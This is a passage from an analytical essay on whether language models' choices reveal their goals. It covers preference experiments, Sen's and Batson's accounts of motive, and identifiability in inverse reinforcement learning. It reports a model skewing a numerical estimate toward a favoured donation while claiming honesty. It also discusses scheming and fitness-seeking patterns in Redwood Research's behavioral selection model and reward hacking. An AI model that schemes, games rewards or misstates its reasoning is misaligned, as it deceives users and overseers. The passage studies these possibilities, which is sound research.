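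Slama and colleagues also had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. An opinion about the recipient has no bearing on the right answer in this task. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no reliable difference. The effects were tiny. One of the two models that favoured preferred recipients was 88.9% accurate for the least preferred and 89.5% accurate for the most preferred. On harder tasks that required tools, the researchers found no reliable effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

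Tagliabue and Dung asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then observed where the models chose to spend their time in a virtual space with four rooms of letters to answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. After a tour of all four, the model could move around freely. In some sessions, entering the favourite room later cost 20 coins and entering the room with criticism cost 2. In others, the model earned 20 coins for entering the room with criticism and 2 for entering the favourite room.

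Across 90 sessions, the models' stated preferences correlated reliably with their behaviour, though more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. The prices make this a better test than free exploration, because researchers can see whether a model gives something up to get what it said it wanted. But both measures could also reflect a habit from training. For example, a model trained in a way that makes it likely to bring up consciousness when asked for a topic may also be likely to open letters about consciousness. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they have to assume the models' choices come from preferences, not from a tendency to please people or from built-in safeguards.

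In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that models' self-reported motivation was related to both their choice of tasks and their performance. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks, and their ratings were stable when repeated. When they later had to pick one of two tasks and carry it out, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate session. Higher ratings also went with better work. The average correlations between motivation and the overall score that a language model gave the result were 0.33 to 0.41.

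That last correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tasks differed in more than how motivating they were. Counting from one to a billion received a low rating, and no model could finish it, so the ratings may partly reflect how doable a task is. Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and changed only a sentence at the start of the prompt. Promising $1,000 for success made the models more likely to choose a task, and calling it futile made them avoid it. Once the models were working, discouraging messages reliably lowered the quality of their work, but encouraging ones did not reliably raise it. The futility message also said there was "no point in trying hard", which a model could take as an instruction. These results fit those of Zhou and Ackerman fairly well, since remarks about how hard to try changed the work while promised rewards had no dependable effect.

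### Altruistic words and altruistic choices

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested 24 models to see whether those that seem more altruistic on one measure also make more altruistic choices. In the first task, the models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" or "other-interest". They scored 0.87 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the second, a questionnaire, they rated their own altruism at an average of 77.5% of the maximum. The third was a set of 17 forced choices, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. The models picked the option that benefited others 65.6% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 48% to 85%.

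Neither of the first two measures reliably predicted the choices. The correlation was 0.22 for the sorting task and 0.36 for the questionnaire. With only 24 models, and many sorting scores close to the maximum, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Andric also notes that the sorting task measures associations between words, not unconscious attitudes. Sorting "selfless" under "other-interest" is mainly evidence that a model can classify the word by its meaning.

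Andric treats the 12-point gap between self-report and choice as overconfidence, but there is no reason to expect the two percentages to match. The self-report figure is a position on a scale of agreement with general statements, while the choice figure is a share of choices in 17 particular scenarios. The models were also prompted to advise a friend, which makes their choices recommendations more than sacrifices of their own.

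*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in strategic games. Preferences estimated from one-off questions gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than those estimated from models' choices in games. A model's answers about sharing can therefore overstate how much it will share when its payoff also depends on what someone else does.

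### Explaining the missing effect

The effort contrast is strong evidence that the models had room to improve, so a ceiling effect probably doesn't explain Zhou and Ackerman's null result. When asked for effort, the models produced work that easily beat their work for the ordinary children's hospital prompt. Their work for high-ranked outcomes beat their work for that same prompt only 48.6% of the time.

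It might also matter that the low-ranked outcomes were seldom bad. In three of the four subject areas, they still involved saving a person or an animal, so an agent that put the same effort into any good cause would produce a null result. The fourth area, policies, was an exception because the bottom of every model's list included measures it might well oppose, such as mass deportation or wider use of the death penalty. Even there, larger utility gaps did not reliably lead to more wins.

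Writing quality may also be a poor measure of motivation. A model cannot clearly tell how much a better paragraph would improve its chances in a competition, so Δp could be close to zero. Persistence is easier to control, and Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that it varies with what models say they like. They told Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. In separate prompts, the models rated how much they would like a donation to go to each recipient. The correlation between these ratings and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini.

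This exploratory experiment used a small set of recipients, and a model might also stop early because a recipient looks suspicious. Still, the experiment measures effort directly, and the researchers excluded refusals so that they wouldn't count declining to start as giving up.

Another of their experiments is more like the writing competition. The user asks for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that commits them to donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Reversing this rule shifted most models' estimates towards the good donation. In one run with the reversed rule, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then worked down to 36 million, which was below the 40 million threshold and so led to the good donation. It repeatedly claimed to be giving its honest estimate while it did this.

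The giraffe bet also makes it unlikely that disbelief in the promise alone explains the null result. A model has little reason to think that an unnamed sponsor will save 1,000 lives because of an essay, but it has little more reason to believe in the bet, and the bet still changed its answer. The two cases differ in other ways, though. In the bet, the model can see exactly which estimates secure the good donation, and one of the causes is explicitly bad, as in Zhou and Ackerman's contrast with harmful causes.

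The remaining explanation is that the ranking reflects a judgement that doesn't motivate the model to act. A film critic can rank a hundred films consistently without going out of her way to see the best one again. Likewise, a model could have absorbed the view that saving more lives is better, and express it whenever someone asks for a comparison, without any tendency to bring that outcome about. Slama and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, that their results probably reflect associations learned in training. They also consider the possibility that training models to be helpful makes them work equally hard for everyone, which would hide preferences that might emerge in other situations.

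### A test that could separate the explanations

No experiment has yet varied both the credibility of the reward and the type of effort. A researcher could fit one ranking of outcomes for each model, then give the model two tasks, writing an essay and retrying a transfer that keeps failing. The reward would be either a bare promise or a real donation backed by receipts from earlier rounds, which the model could check. The explanations make different predictions about how results would differ between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes.

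| Explanation | Essay, bare promise | Essay, real donation | Retrying, bare promise | Retrying, real donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking is only a judgement | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The model doesn't believe the promise | No effect | More effort | No effect | More effort |
| Writing quality is the wrong outlet | No effect | No effect | More effort | More effort |

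Adding a direct request for effort to each task would check for a ceiling, because a model already doing its best should not respond to the request either. It would be harder to tell whether helpfulness training or a mere judgement explains the results, since both could produce no effect in any column. Comparing versions of the same model with more and less of that training would help distinguish them.

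The results from Betley and colleagues look most like the third row, but they used different models, and their liking scores were direct ratings, not utilities fitted to choices. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest frontier models because of the cost. This gap is important because Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and their influence on behaviour might grow too. Slama and colleagues point out that this influence might not grow, in which case larger models would have more coherent preferences with no more effect on what they do.

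### Motivational force and ultimate goals

If a model did work harder to bring about an outcome because it ranked that outcome highly, the preference would motivate its behaviour, but the outcome might still not be an ultimate goal. Like a fitted utility, V includes the outcome's value as a means to other things. A model that expected the user's approval once a charity received its money could therefore retry the transfer as persistently as one that wanted the charity's beneficiaries to be better off.

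In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two day trips for a group of friends. Many models favoured the activities they had rated highly. In most of these cases, a model's own preference ratings explained this bias better than its ratings of how good each activity would be for the users. For Claude Opus 4.8 at a very high reasoning setting, the ratings of how good the activities would be for the users explained it better. Claude may therefore have favoured certain trips because it expected them to be good for the users, and it might have cared about that only as a way to win their approval.

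## Listing the goals that could lie behind the same choice

A model might reliably offer a stranger $50, and work hard to make sure the money arrives, for any of several reasons. Economists and philosophers have long had the same difficulty inferring people's motives from their choices. In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) attacked the assumption that people always pursue their own interests, and much of the later discussion uses his terms.

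### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished sympathy, in which concern for others directly affects one's own welfare, from commitment, in which a person chooses an act while expecting it to bring them less welfare than another available act. In his example, someone who is sickened by knowing that others are being tortured feels sympathy, while someone who feels no worse off but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it shows commitment.

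Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that sympathy may be only a feeling. Someone can be pleased that a stranger received money from somebody else without taking any action that needs a motive to explain it. Sympathy becomes a possible motive only when people can do something for the person they feel it for.

Sen also told a story about two boys, A and B, who find a large apple and a small one. A tells B to choose, and B takes the large apple. When A complains that this is unfair, B asks which one A would have taken. A says he would have taken the small one. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

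Sen comments that A would indeed have lost nothing if his answer had come from sympathy. In that case, A would have taken the small apple because B's enjoyment of the large one pleased him more than eating it himself, and B's choice gave him that outcome. A's anger suggests that he would have been happier with the large apple and would have given it up out of commitment, perhaps to good manners.

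A's choice of the small apple would look the same either way. A's feelings when he gets the same apple without having chosen it separate the two explanations. But this evidence is open to doubt, because A might have let B choose in the hope that B would politely leave him the large apple. He would then be angry out of self-interest. In a chapter on this story, Peacock reads it as a case of following a norm and discusses Geoffrey Brennan's doubt that it shows commitment at all.

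### Why one ordering is not enough

Economic theory usually gives each person a single preference ordering. This ordering describes what the person chooses, measures how well off they are, and may also represent their view of what ought to happen. Sen argued that one ordering cannot do all of this.

For example, suppose a player in the dictator game would be better off keeping more money, thinks an even split is right, and gives $25. The possible splits can be ordered in three ways: by how much they benefit the player, by how right the player thinks they are, and by which the player would choose.

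| What the ordering represents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own welfare | Give $0 | Give $25 | Give $50 |
| Moral judgement | Give $50 | Give $25 | Give $0 |
| Actual choice | Give $25 | Give $50 | Give $0 |

An observer who sees only the choices can recover only the bottom row. An observer who read that row as the player's welfare would conclude that the player gains by giving away $25, and one who read it as the player's morality would conclude that the player thinks $50 is too generous, both of which are odd conclusions.

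The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed two orderings for each person, one of ethical preferences and one of subjective preferences. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that Sen considered this an advance but objected that it does not settle what to choose when the two conflict. Sen proposed ranking the orderings themselves. The player who gives $25 might rank the moral ordering above the one he acts on, and so wish he were more generous, but a record of his offers would not include that wish.

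Daniel Hausman replied to Sen that one ordering is enough if economists are careful about what it means. On his view, as Peter and Schmid (2005) summarise it in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, a preference is a ranking that takes everything into account, including the person's commitments. The player's total ranking puts $25 first partly because of his sense of fairness.

Hausman keeps the single ordering by giving up the idea that it measures welfare. If he is right, a utility function fitted to a model's choices describes at best the model's total ranking, and the model's goals are among the factors that produced that ranking. Sen would put the goals into separate orderings. The difference matters little to someone trying to find out an AI system's ultimate goals, because on either view the fitted function does not reveal which goals are behind it.

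### Acting on goals that are not one's own

Sen later made the more radical claim that people can act on something other than their own goals. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, explains that he divided the assumption of self-interest into three: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption, her only goal is her own welfare, and she chooses so as to achieve her own goals, whatever they are. Sympathy conflicts only with the first assumption. Commitment conflicts with the second, and Sen thought it could also conflict with the third. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he argued that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others.

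An interpreter may faithfully translate a speech that she thinks is foolish. She chooses her words carefully so that the speaker can persuade the audience, though she does not want to persuade them herself. On Sen's account, she may be following a rule of her profession rather than pursuing any goal of her own.

The philosopher Philip Pettit doubts that this makes sense. On the usual picture of action, a person acts because she wants something and believes the act will help to bring it about, so any goal that moves her is already her own. His paper *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005) suggests that Sen is describing a person who forms a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that gives priority to someone else's good. On this reading, the interpreter has adopted the goal of conveying the speech, and she will drop it when the speech is over.

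Cudd treats the disagreement as a dilemma. If the interpreter's reason comes from outside her, the translation doesn't seem to express her agency, but if it comes from within, she is acting on a goal of her own. Cudd proposes that some commitments are tacit and regulate what a person does without ever becoming conscious or explicit. On this broader view, following a norm can count as agency even when the person has no goal in mind.

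Language models raise the same issue whenever they follow a user's instructions. If Pettit's account applies to a model that writes a persuasive letter for a user, the prompt can give the model a goal, that the letter succeed, which lasts only as long as the conversation. If Cudd's account applies, the model may be following a rule that never becomes a goal. The large effects of roles on dictator-game offers are compatible with either account.

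### Batson's four ultimate goals

Batson classified motives by their ultimate goals rather than their effect on the agent's welfare. Batson and colleagues describe four motives for helping in a community, each with its own goal. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) gives justice and fairness as examples of principles people may want to uphold. The table lists the four motives as they apply to the $50 offer, with the closest term from Sen for each.

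| Batson's motive | Ultimate goal | Possible reason for offering $50 | Closest term in Sen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | One's own welfare | The giver wants the good feeling or the praise that follows | Self-interest or sympathy |
| Altruism | Another person's welfare | The giver wants the stranger to be better off | Commitment |
| Collectivism | A group's welfare | The giver wants people in the group to be able to rely on each other | Commitment |
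| Principlism | Upholding a moral principle | The giver thinks that equal division is fair | Commitment |

Sen's commitment therefore covers three of Batson's motives, while acting from what Sen calls sympathy is a kind of egoism. His term is easy to misread, because in everyday speech a sympathetic person helps other people for those people's sake.

Peacock's reading of Sen makes the difference precise. An action is based on sympathy, in Sen's sense, if it meets three conditions:

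- It makes another person better off.
- It makes the person who acts better off.
- The person acts because of this personal benefit and would not have acted without the prospect of it.

Under the last condition, the other person's gain is a means and the giver's own welfare is the ultimate goal. In altruism as Batson defines it, the ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. Sen called helping from sympathy "self-interested benevolence". He also recognised another kind of altruism, in which the other person's welfare remains a separate concern.

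Someone can feel sympathy without acting because of it, in which case the good feeling is only a by-product. Sen himself wrote that the existence of sympathy does not mean that every helpful act is based on it.

An act can also be commitment without being altruism. Peacock gives the example of someone who helps another person in order to obey God's commandments. Sen would call this commitment, because her reason doesn't depend on her own welfare. But it isn't altruism in Batson's sense, because the other person's welfare is a means to obeying God.

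An act can satisfy a commitment and also happen to be the best available one for the agent. Sen therefore added a broader definition of commitment, which includes such acts as long as personal welfare is not the reason for them. The test is whether the person would have made the same choice had she expected it not to maximise her welfare. Peacock concludes that a committed choice is compatible with any expected effect on the agent's welfare, from the best to the worst. A list of payoffs therefore cannot show whether a choice was committed, because that depends only on the reason for it.

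Peacock uses this to solve a puzzle in Sen's first definition. Suppose a woman gives away $50 for the pleasure of helping, although she expects that keeping it would leave her better off overall. Her act is based on sympathy, since she does it for a personal benefit, but it also seems to be a commitment, since she chooses the option with less expected welfare. On Peacock's account, it is not a commitment, because she would not have given the money without expecting that pleasure.

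An egoist could try to explain any helpful act by saying that the helper was really after a psychological benefit, such as pride or relief from guilt. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, reports an argument by Sober and Wilson that social psychology has not been able to prove altruism because someone can always suggest a further benefit of this kind. However, being able to invent such an explanation doesn't make it likely, and an explanation that fits every possible act predicts nothing about the next one.

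These categories need some adjustment for AI. If a language model has no welfare, it cannot act from sympathy in Sen's sense or from egoism in Batson's. It might still pursue approval as an end, in the limited sense that it chooses whatever it predicts people will approve of.

### Refusing the last apple

Choices sometimes contain a hint that a rule lies behind them. Suppose a dinner guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two, but goes without when it holds only one. Her choices imply:

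Two apples: u(apple) > u(going without)
One apple: u(going without) > u(apple)

No assignment of numbers satisfies both lines, and the guest has violated the weak axiom of revealed preference. Her behaviour shows menu dependence, in which a choice between two options depends on what else is available. Cudd retells Sen's version, in which people take turns picking from a basket of apples and mangoes. Someone who prefers mangoes may take an apple if only one mango is left.

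The rule "don't take the last one" explains this easily. The rule depends on what is on the menu, so a ranking of types of fruit cannot express it. But a choice that depends on the menu does not prove that the chooser follows a rule. In Cudd's version, the person does not want to look greedy, which is a concern for approval. She might also want to leave a mango for the next person, which could be altruism.

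A defender of utility functions can reply that the options were badly described. The last apple is a different option from an apple with another left beside it, and once the description includes this difference, the guest is perfectly consistent:

u(apple with another left) > u(going without) > u(last apple)

This reply is correct as far as it goes, but if every difference between two menus can create a new option, then no option ever appears twice, and the weak axiom can't rule out any set of choices as inconsistent. To avoid this, the economist has to decide which differences matter to the chooser, which requires assumptions about what the chooser cares about. Cudd explains that revealed-preference theory had tried to do without such assumptions.

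A language model deciding how much money to give a stranger might always pick the middle amount on the list. Given a choice of $0, $25, $50, $75 and $100, it gives $50. Given only $0, $25 and $50, it gives $25, even though $50 is still available. An observer who had seen only the longer list would conclude that the model favours even splits. The model's choices would be consistent again if each option's description included whether it was the middle amount, but the resulting utility function would be about positions on a list, not about the stranger.

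### Candidates that training adds

Developers adjust a language model according to its answers, and this adds explanations that Sen and Batson had no reason to consider. The simplest is the learned rule of dividing equally. Batson's principlism may produce the same offer, but a principled agent would look for another way to uphold fairness if the obvious one failed, whereas a model with a learned rule would not.

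The model's goal could also be approval, which comes from people, or reward, which is only a score. Of the two goals, only reward would give the model a reason to exploit a fault in a scoring program that nobody is watching.

The model might also be playing a character. Learning to predict text means learning to imitate very different speakers, and developers then train the model to reply as a helpful assistant. It may offer $50 because a helpful assistant would. The drop in Llama's offers when "selfish" replaced "generous" in the prompt fits this explanation well, but the drop is not conclusive, since a model with its own goals might also follow the word as an instruction.

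A model that is playing a character might aim to stay in character, or it might predict the character's next words without aiming at anything. The character may also care about the stranger. It is then unclear whether the stranger's welfare is a goal of the model or only of the character, and the answer probably depends on how easily another prompt can replace that character.

### The behavioral selection model

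The behavioral selection model, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to doubt that training would favour one of these explanations over the others. In this model, "cognitive patterns" are parts of an AI system's internal processing that influence its actions, and training strengthens the patterns whose actions score well. To predict which patterns will still be influential once people are using the system, one asks which of them cause actions that lead to their own selection.

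Three quite different kinds of pattern do well by this standard:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or continued influence over the system's behaviour, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and aims at being selected because this will later give it the power to get what it wants.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims and habits that happened to score well in training, such as flattering the user.

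If judges prefer even splits, all three will offer $50. Training acts on the offer and the score, so it gives them equal support.

Suppose, as a simplification, that three motives can determine a model's offers, and that each round of training multiplies a motive's weight by the score its offer earns. Concern for the stranger and desire for approval both lead to $50, which scores 1. Greed leads to $0, which scores 0.2. If all three start with equal weight, after three rounds the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.008. Greed has almost disappeared, but concern and approval-seeking are still equal. If concern had started with twice the weight of approval-seeking, it would still have twice the weight. Real training algorithms are much more complicated, but the same reasoning applies. When two motives always produce the same scored behaviour, the scores cannot favour one over the other, so any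 difference between them must come from somewhere else, such as what the model learned from the text it was first trained on.

The tie holds only if the motives produce exactly the same behaviour. Judges make mistakes, and a model that aims at approval will exploit those mistakes where a model that cares about the stranger will not. In the same calculation, if approval-seeking scores 1 on average and concern scores 0.95, approval-seeking will have 13 times the weight of concern after 50 rounds. Imperfect judges can therefore favour the worse motive. An observer who knew where the judges were imperfect could also infer something about which motive training favoured.

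The behavioral selection model also helps interpret reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. A system might do this because it wants the score, because it wants to look successful, or because it has picked up separate habits that worked on the training tasks. The motive matters when circumstances change, because a system that competently pursues reward may find new ways of getting it, while habits tuned to the training tasks are less likely to produce a workable plan.

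The model leaves out a lot, most notably the possibility that a system's motives change when it reflects on them. It also does not include an estimate of how common each kind of pattern is in current systems. It gives a reason to treat good behaviour in training as weak evidence about motives, but it does not show that any particular system is scheming.

### Whether reward creates a goal of getting reward

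Reward can produce a goal that is not about reward. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* separates two claims about people that are easily confused on this point. Inferential hedonism holds that people have ultimate desires only about their own pleasure and pain. Reinforcement hedonism holds that people's ultimate desires may be about anything, but that only association with pleasure or pain strengthens them. The paper argues for reinforcement hedonism and against inferential hedonism.

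Under that combination, a child who enjoys her parents' warmth whenever she shares her toys may come to want other children to be happy. The pleasure strengthened her desire, but it is a desire about the other children. A high score could likewise strengthen a language model's concern for the stranger.

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, distinguish two kinds of altruism, both of which involve an ultimate desire to help others. In classical altruism, the desire is at least partly for the others' sake. In nonclassical altruism, the desire exists because it benefits the helper. They argue that classical altruism is adaptive when helping is reliably useful from one generation to the next, so that organisms need not learn the desire to help, and that nonclassical altruism is adaptive when organisms can usefully learn it. A language model acquires its dispositions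 through training rather than inheriting them from parents, so any concern it has for a stranger would look more like the nonclassical kind. The comparison is loose, because it is far from clear that helping benefits a model.

Training could still produce a goal of getting reward. If a model can recognise when its answers are being scored, and if aiming for a high score has worked better than aiming for the stranger's welfare, training may well have strengthened the first aim. Knowing that developers used reward is therefore not enough to tell whether the model has this goal.

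### Four ways to reach $50

We can write down four of these candidates exactly for the original example. Let g be the number of dollars the model gives to the stranger, so that it keeps 100 − g.

| Candidate | Utility or rule | Value at $25 | Value at $50 | Value at $75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's welfare, alongside the model's own | U = ln(g) + ln(100 − g) | 7.54 | 7.82 | 7.54 |
| Commitment to fairness | U = −\|g − (100 − g)\| | −50 | 0 | −50 |
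| Learned rule | If the prompt asks for a division, return half of the total | None | Returns this | None |
| Approval | U = 1 − ((g − 50)/50)² | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The formula in the first line includes the model's own share as well as the recipient's welfare, because a model that cared only about the recipient's welfare would give away the whole $100. The logarithms make each extra dollar matter less to someone who already has more. As g increases, the first term rises at a rate of 1/g and the second falls at a rate of 1/(100 − g), so the total is highest when these rates are equal, at g = 50.

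The fairness formula measures the gap between the two shares, which is zero at $50. It includes the commitment in a total ranking, as Hausman would. Sen might instead say that the model ranks the offers some other way and sets that ranking aside to be fair. The learned rule calculates half of 100 without comparing any outcomes. The approval formula assumes that the user most approves of an even split and approves less the further an offer is from $50 in either direction.

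All four candidate goals lead to an offer of $50. In-Mind's *Altruism* compares one helpful act with two possible ultimate goals to one equation with two unknowns, and here there is one offer and four possible goals. Repeating the question does not help, because each goal leads to the same offer every time. Changing the size of the pot does not help either if users approve most of an even split whatever the total. All four goals would then lead to an offer of $100 out of $200, so the finding by Cook and colleagues that pot size hardly affects the share is not evidence for one goal over another.

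A fitted number can hide the problem. Suppose a researcher adopts the first formula but lets the data determine how much weight, w, the recipient gets:

U = w × ln(g) + (1 − w) × ln(100 − g)

This function is highest when g = 100w, so Llama's average offer of 46.4% would give a weight of 0.464, and the human average of about 28% would give 0.28. The formula included concern for another person before the researcher collected any data, so fitting it to the offers does not show that this concern produced them. A model that followed a rule or wanted approval would also receive a weight.

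Like u(m, s) earlier, the first formula leaves the ultimate goal open. Economists such as Gary Becker put concern for others into a person's own utility function, so ln(g) could stand for the pleasure the giver takes in the stranger's gain, as in Sen's sympathy. It could also stand for the stranger's welfare, which the giver might value for its own sake, as in Batson's altruism. Both givers would make the same choice in every division of money the formula covers.

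## Working out what choices leave undetermined

When an act brings about several good things at once, the choice to do it cannot show which of them the agent was after. Suppose a model's utility depends on the user's approval and on whether somebody gets help:

U = a × approval + b × help

Approval and help each equal 1 when they happen and 0 when they don't. The weights a and b measure how much each matters to the model. In every request so far, the user approved exactly when the model helped someone, so helping was worth a + b and not helping was worth 0. We can infer the sum of the weights from these choices, but not each weight separately, because many pairs of weights have the same sum.

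| a | b | Help and approval | Neither | Help without approval | Approval without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

As long as approval and help go together, all four models behave identically. The model in the last row would prefer people to be worse off, but it helps as reliably as the others because helping is its only way to win approval.

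Now suppose a user would be annoyed if the model warned a customer about a faulty product. Warning the customer is worth b and staying quiet is worth a, so the choice shows which weight is larger. If the model chooses with some randomness, how often it chooses each option also indicates how much larger that weight is. For example, if a + b = 1 and a − b = 0.4, then a = 0.7 and b = 0.3.

Statisticians say that data *identify* a quantity when only one value of it fits the data. Requests in which approval and help coincide identify only the sum of their weights. Adding requests in which they conflict identifies both weights. But b, the weight on help, may include the value of help as a means to something else, as any fitted utility may.

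### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Most tasks take several steps, and researchers often describe them as Markov decision processes. Each consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now is worth 9 now. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to search for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to search for rewards that would explain a given policy.

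In an early paper on the inverse problem, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. The agent gets the current state's reward whatever it does, so its actions differ only in where they lead. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action would lead to next states worth more on average than those its chosen action leads to.

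Many reward functions meet this condition. One of them gives the same reward everywhere, which makes every action equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this case "pathological". An agent with a constant reward would have no reason to choose one action consistently, so a long and orderly record of choices is some evidence against a constant reward. Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Their rule gives an engineer a usable reward function, but it doesn't provide evidence that the agent has that reward.

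### Moving reward from the end to the means

The ambiguity also affects reward functions that do predict consistent behaviour. Developers sometimes add rewards for intermediate steps so that a system learns faster, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their rule assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state and changes the reward for each step as follows:

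new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose a model can either fill in a form and then send money to a stranger, or do another job, which is worth 7 and ends the task. The original reward function gives 10 for sending the money and nothing for filling in the form. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 once the form is complete and 0 at the start and end.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
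|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the form | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Do the other job | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Send the money | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Leave the form unsent | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

Filling in the form and sending the money is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards, and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the new ones. Filling in the form without sending the money is worth 0 under both, and the other job is worth 7 under both. Since each complete course of action has the same total under both reward functions, filling in the form and sending the money is best under both.

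The two functions assign the reward to different steps, though. Under the original rewards, completing the form matters only because it allows the model to send the money. Under the new ones, completing the form earns 9 and sending the money earns nothing. Choices between complete courses of action cannot show whether the model's ultimate goal is to send the money or to complete the form.

Without the deduction on leaving the form state, a model that could discard a form and start again would do best to fill in forms forever. Ng and colleagues showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, only additions that follow their rule and rescaling of all the rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. They traced some well-known faults in shaped rewards to additions that break this rule.

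### Knowing the whole policy

Some uncertainty comes only from having too few observations. If approval and help conflict in 1% of requests, a log of 1,000 requests contains about ten that provide evidence about the difference between a and b. If the model chose approval in seven of those ten, its true rate of choosing approval could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. If it chose approval in 700 of 1,000 conflicts, the range would narrow to about 67% to 73%.

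Cao and colleagues separate the task of estimating a policy from that of inferring the reward behind it. Anyone who watches an agent for long enough in every state can learn the policy as precisely as they like. The second task remains difficult even with perfect knowledge of the policy. To show this, Cao and colleagues consider an agent that picks better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones. They prove that every reward function compatible with its policy has this form:

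reward(s, a) = λ × log π(a given s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here π(a given s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ measures how random its choices are. The total value of being in state s, including the rewards the agent expects later, is v(s). The policy does not restrict v, so an observer can choose any value for each state and calculate a reward function that fits the policy perfectly. The last two terms have the same form as the shaping term, with −v in place of Φ.

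Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and five actions in each, a reward function consists of 500 numbers. The policy contains only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state, no matter how much behaviour we observe.

A language model's policy covers every possible prompt, including prompts in which approval and help conflict. Someone who knew the whole policy could use the model's answers to those prompts to distinguish the reward function (1, 0) from (0, 1). But knowing everything the model would do in the form-filling task would not be enough, because both reward functions lead to the same behaviour throughout that task.

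### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It considers machines that learn human preferences by watching people, who often make mistakes. If a person misses a train, an observer who assumes perfect rationality would have to conclude that she wanted to miss it.

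Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. They prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Suppose an agent always gives money to a stranger when it could keep the money. Each row of this table fits that behaviour perfectly.

| Reward function | Planner |
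|---|---|
| Positive when the stranger gains | Picks the option with the highest reward |
| Negative when the stranger gains | Picks the option with the lowest reward |
| Zero for everything | Gives the money regardless of the reward |
| 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 otherwise | Picks the option with the highest immediate reward |

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, gives little reason to reject the second row, although it looks absurd and most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. The two explanations are therefore almost equally simple, even though they attribute opposite goals to the agent.

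A preference for simple explanations may even favour the third row. Any reward function and planner that fit the agent must together contain enough information to generate its policy, so they cannot be much simpler than the policy. The explanation with zero rewards consists of the policy and very little else, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a human being would be much longer because it would have to specify how each bias works, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation a short program.

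The third row is clearly a bad explanation of a human's choices, but it is the formal counterpart of a learned rule, which is a serious candidate for explaining a language model's choices. A preference for simplicity might therefore point in the right direction here. It still could not distinguish a model that wants the stranger to gain from one that wants the stranger to lose but chooses whatever least serves that goal.

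### What narrows the possibilities

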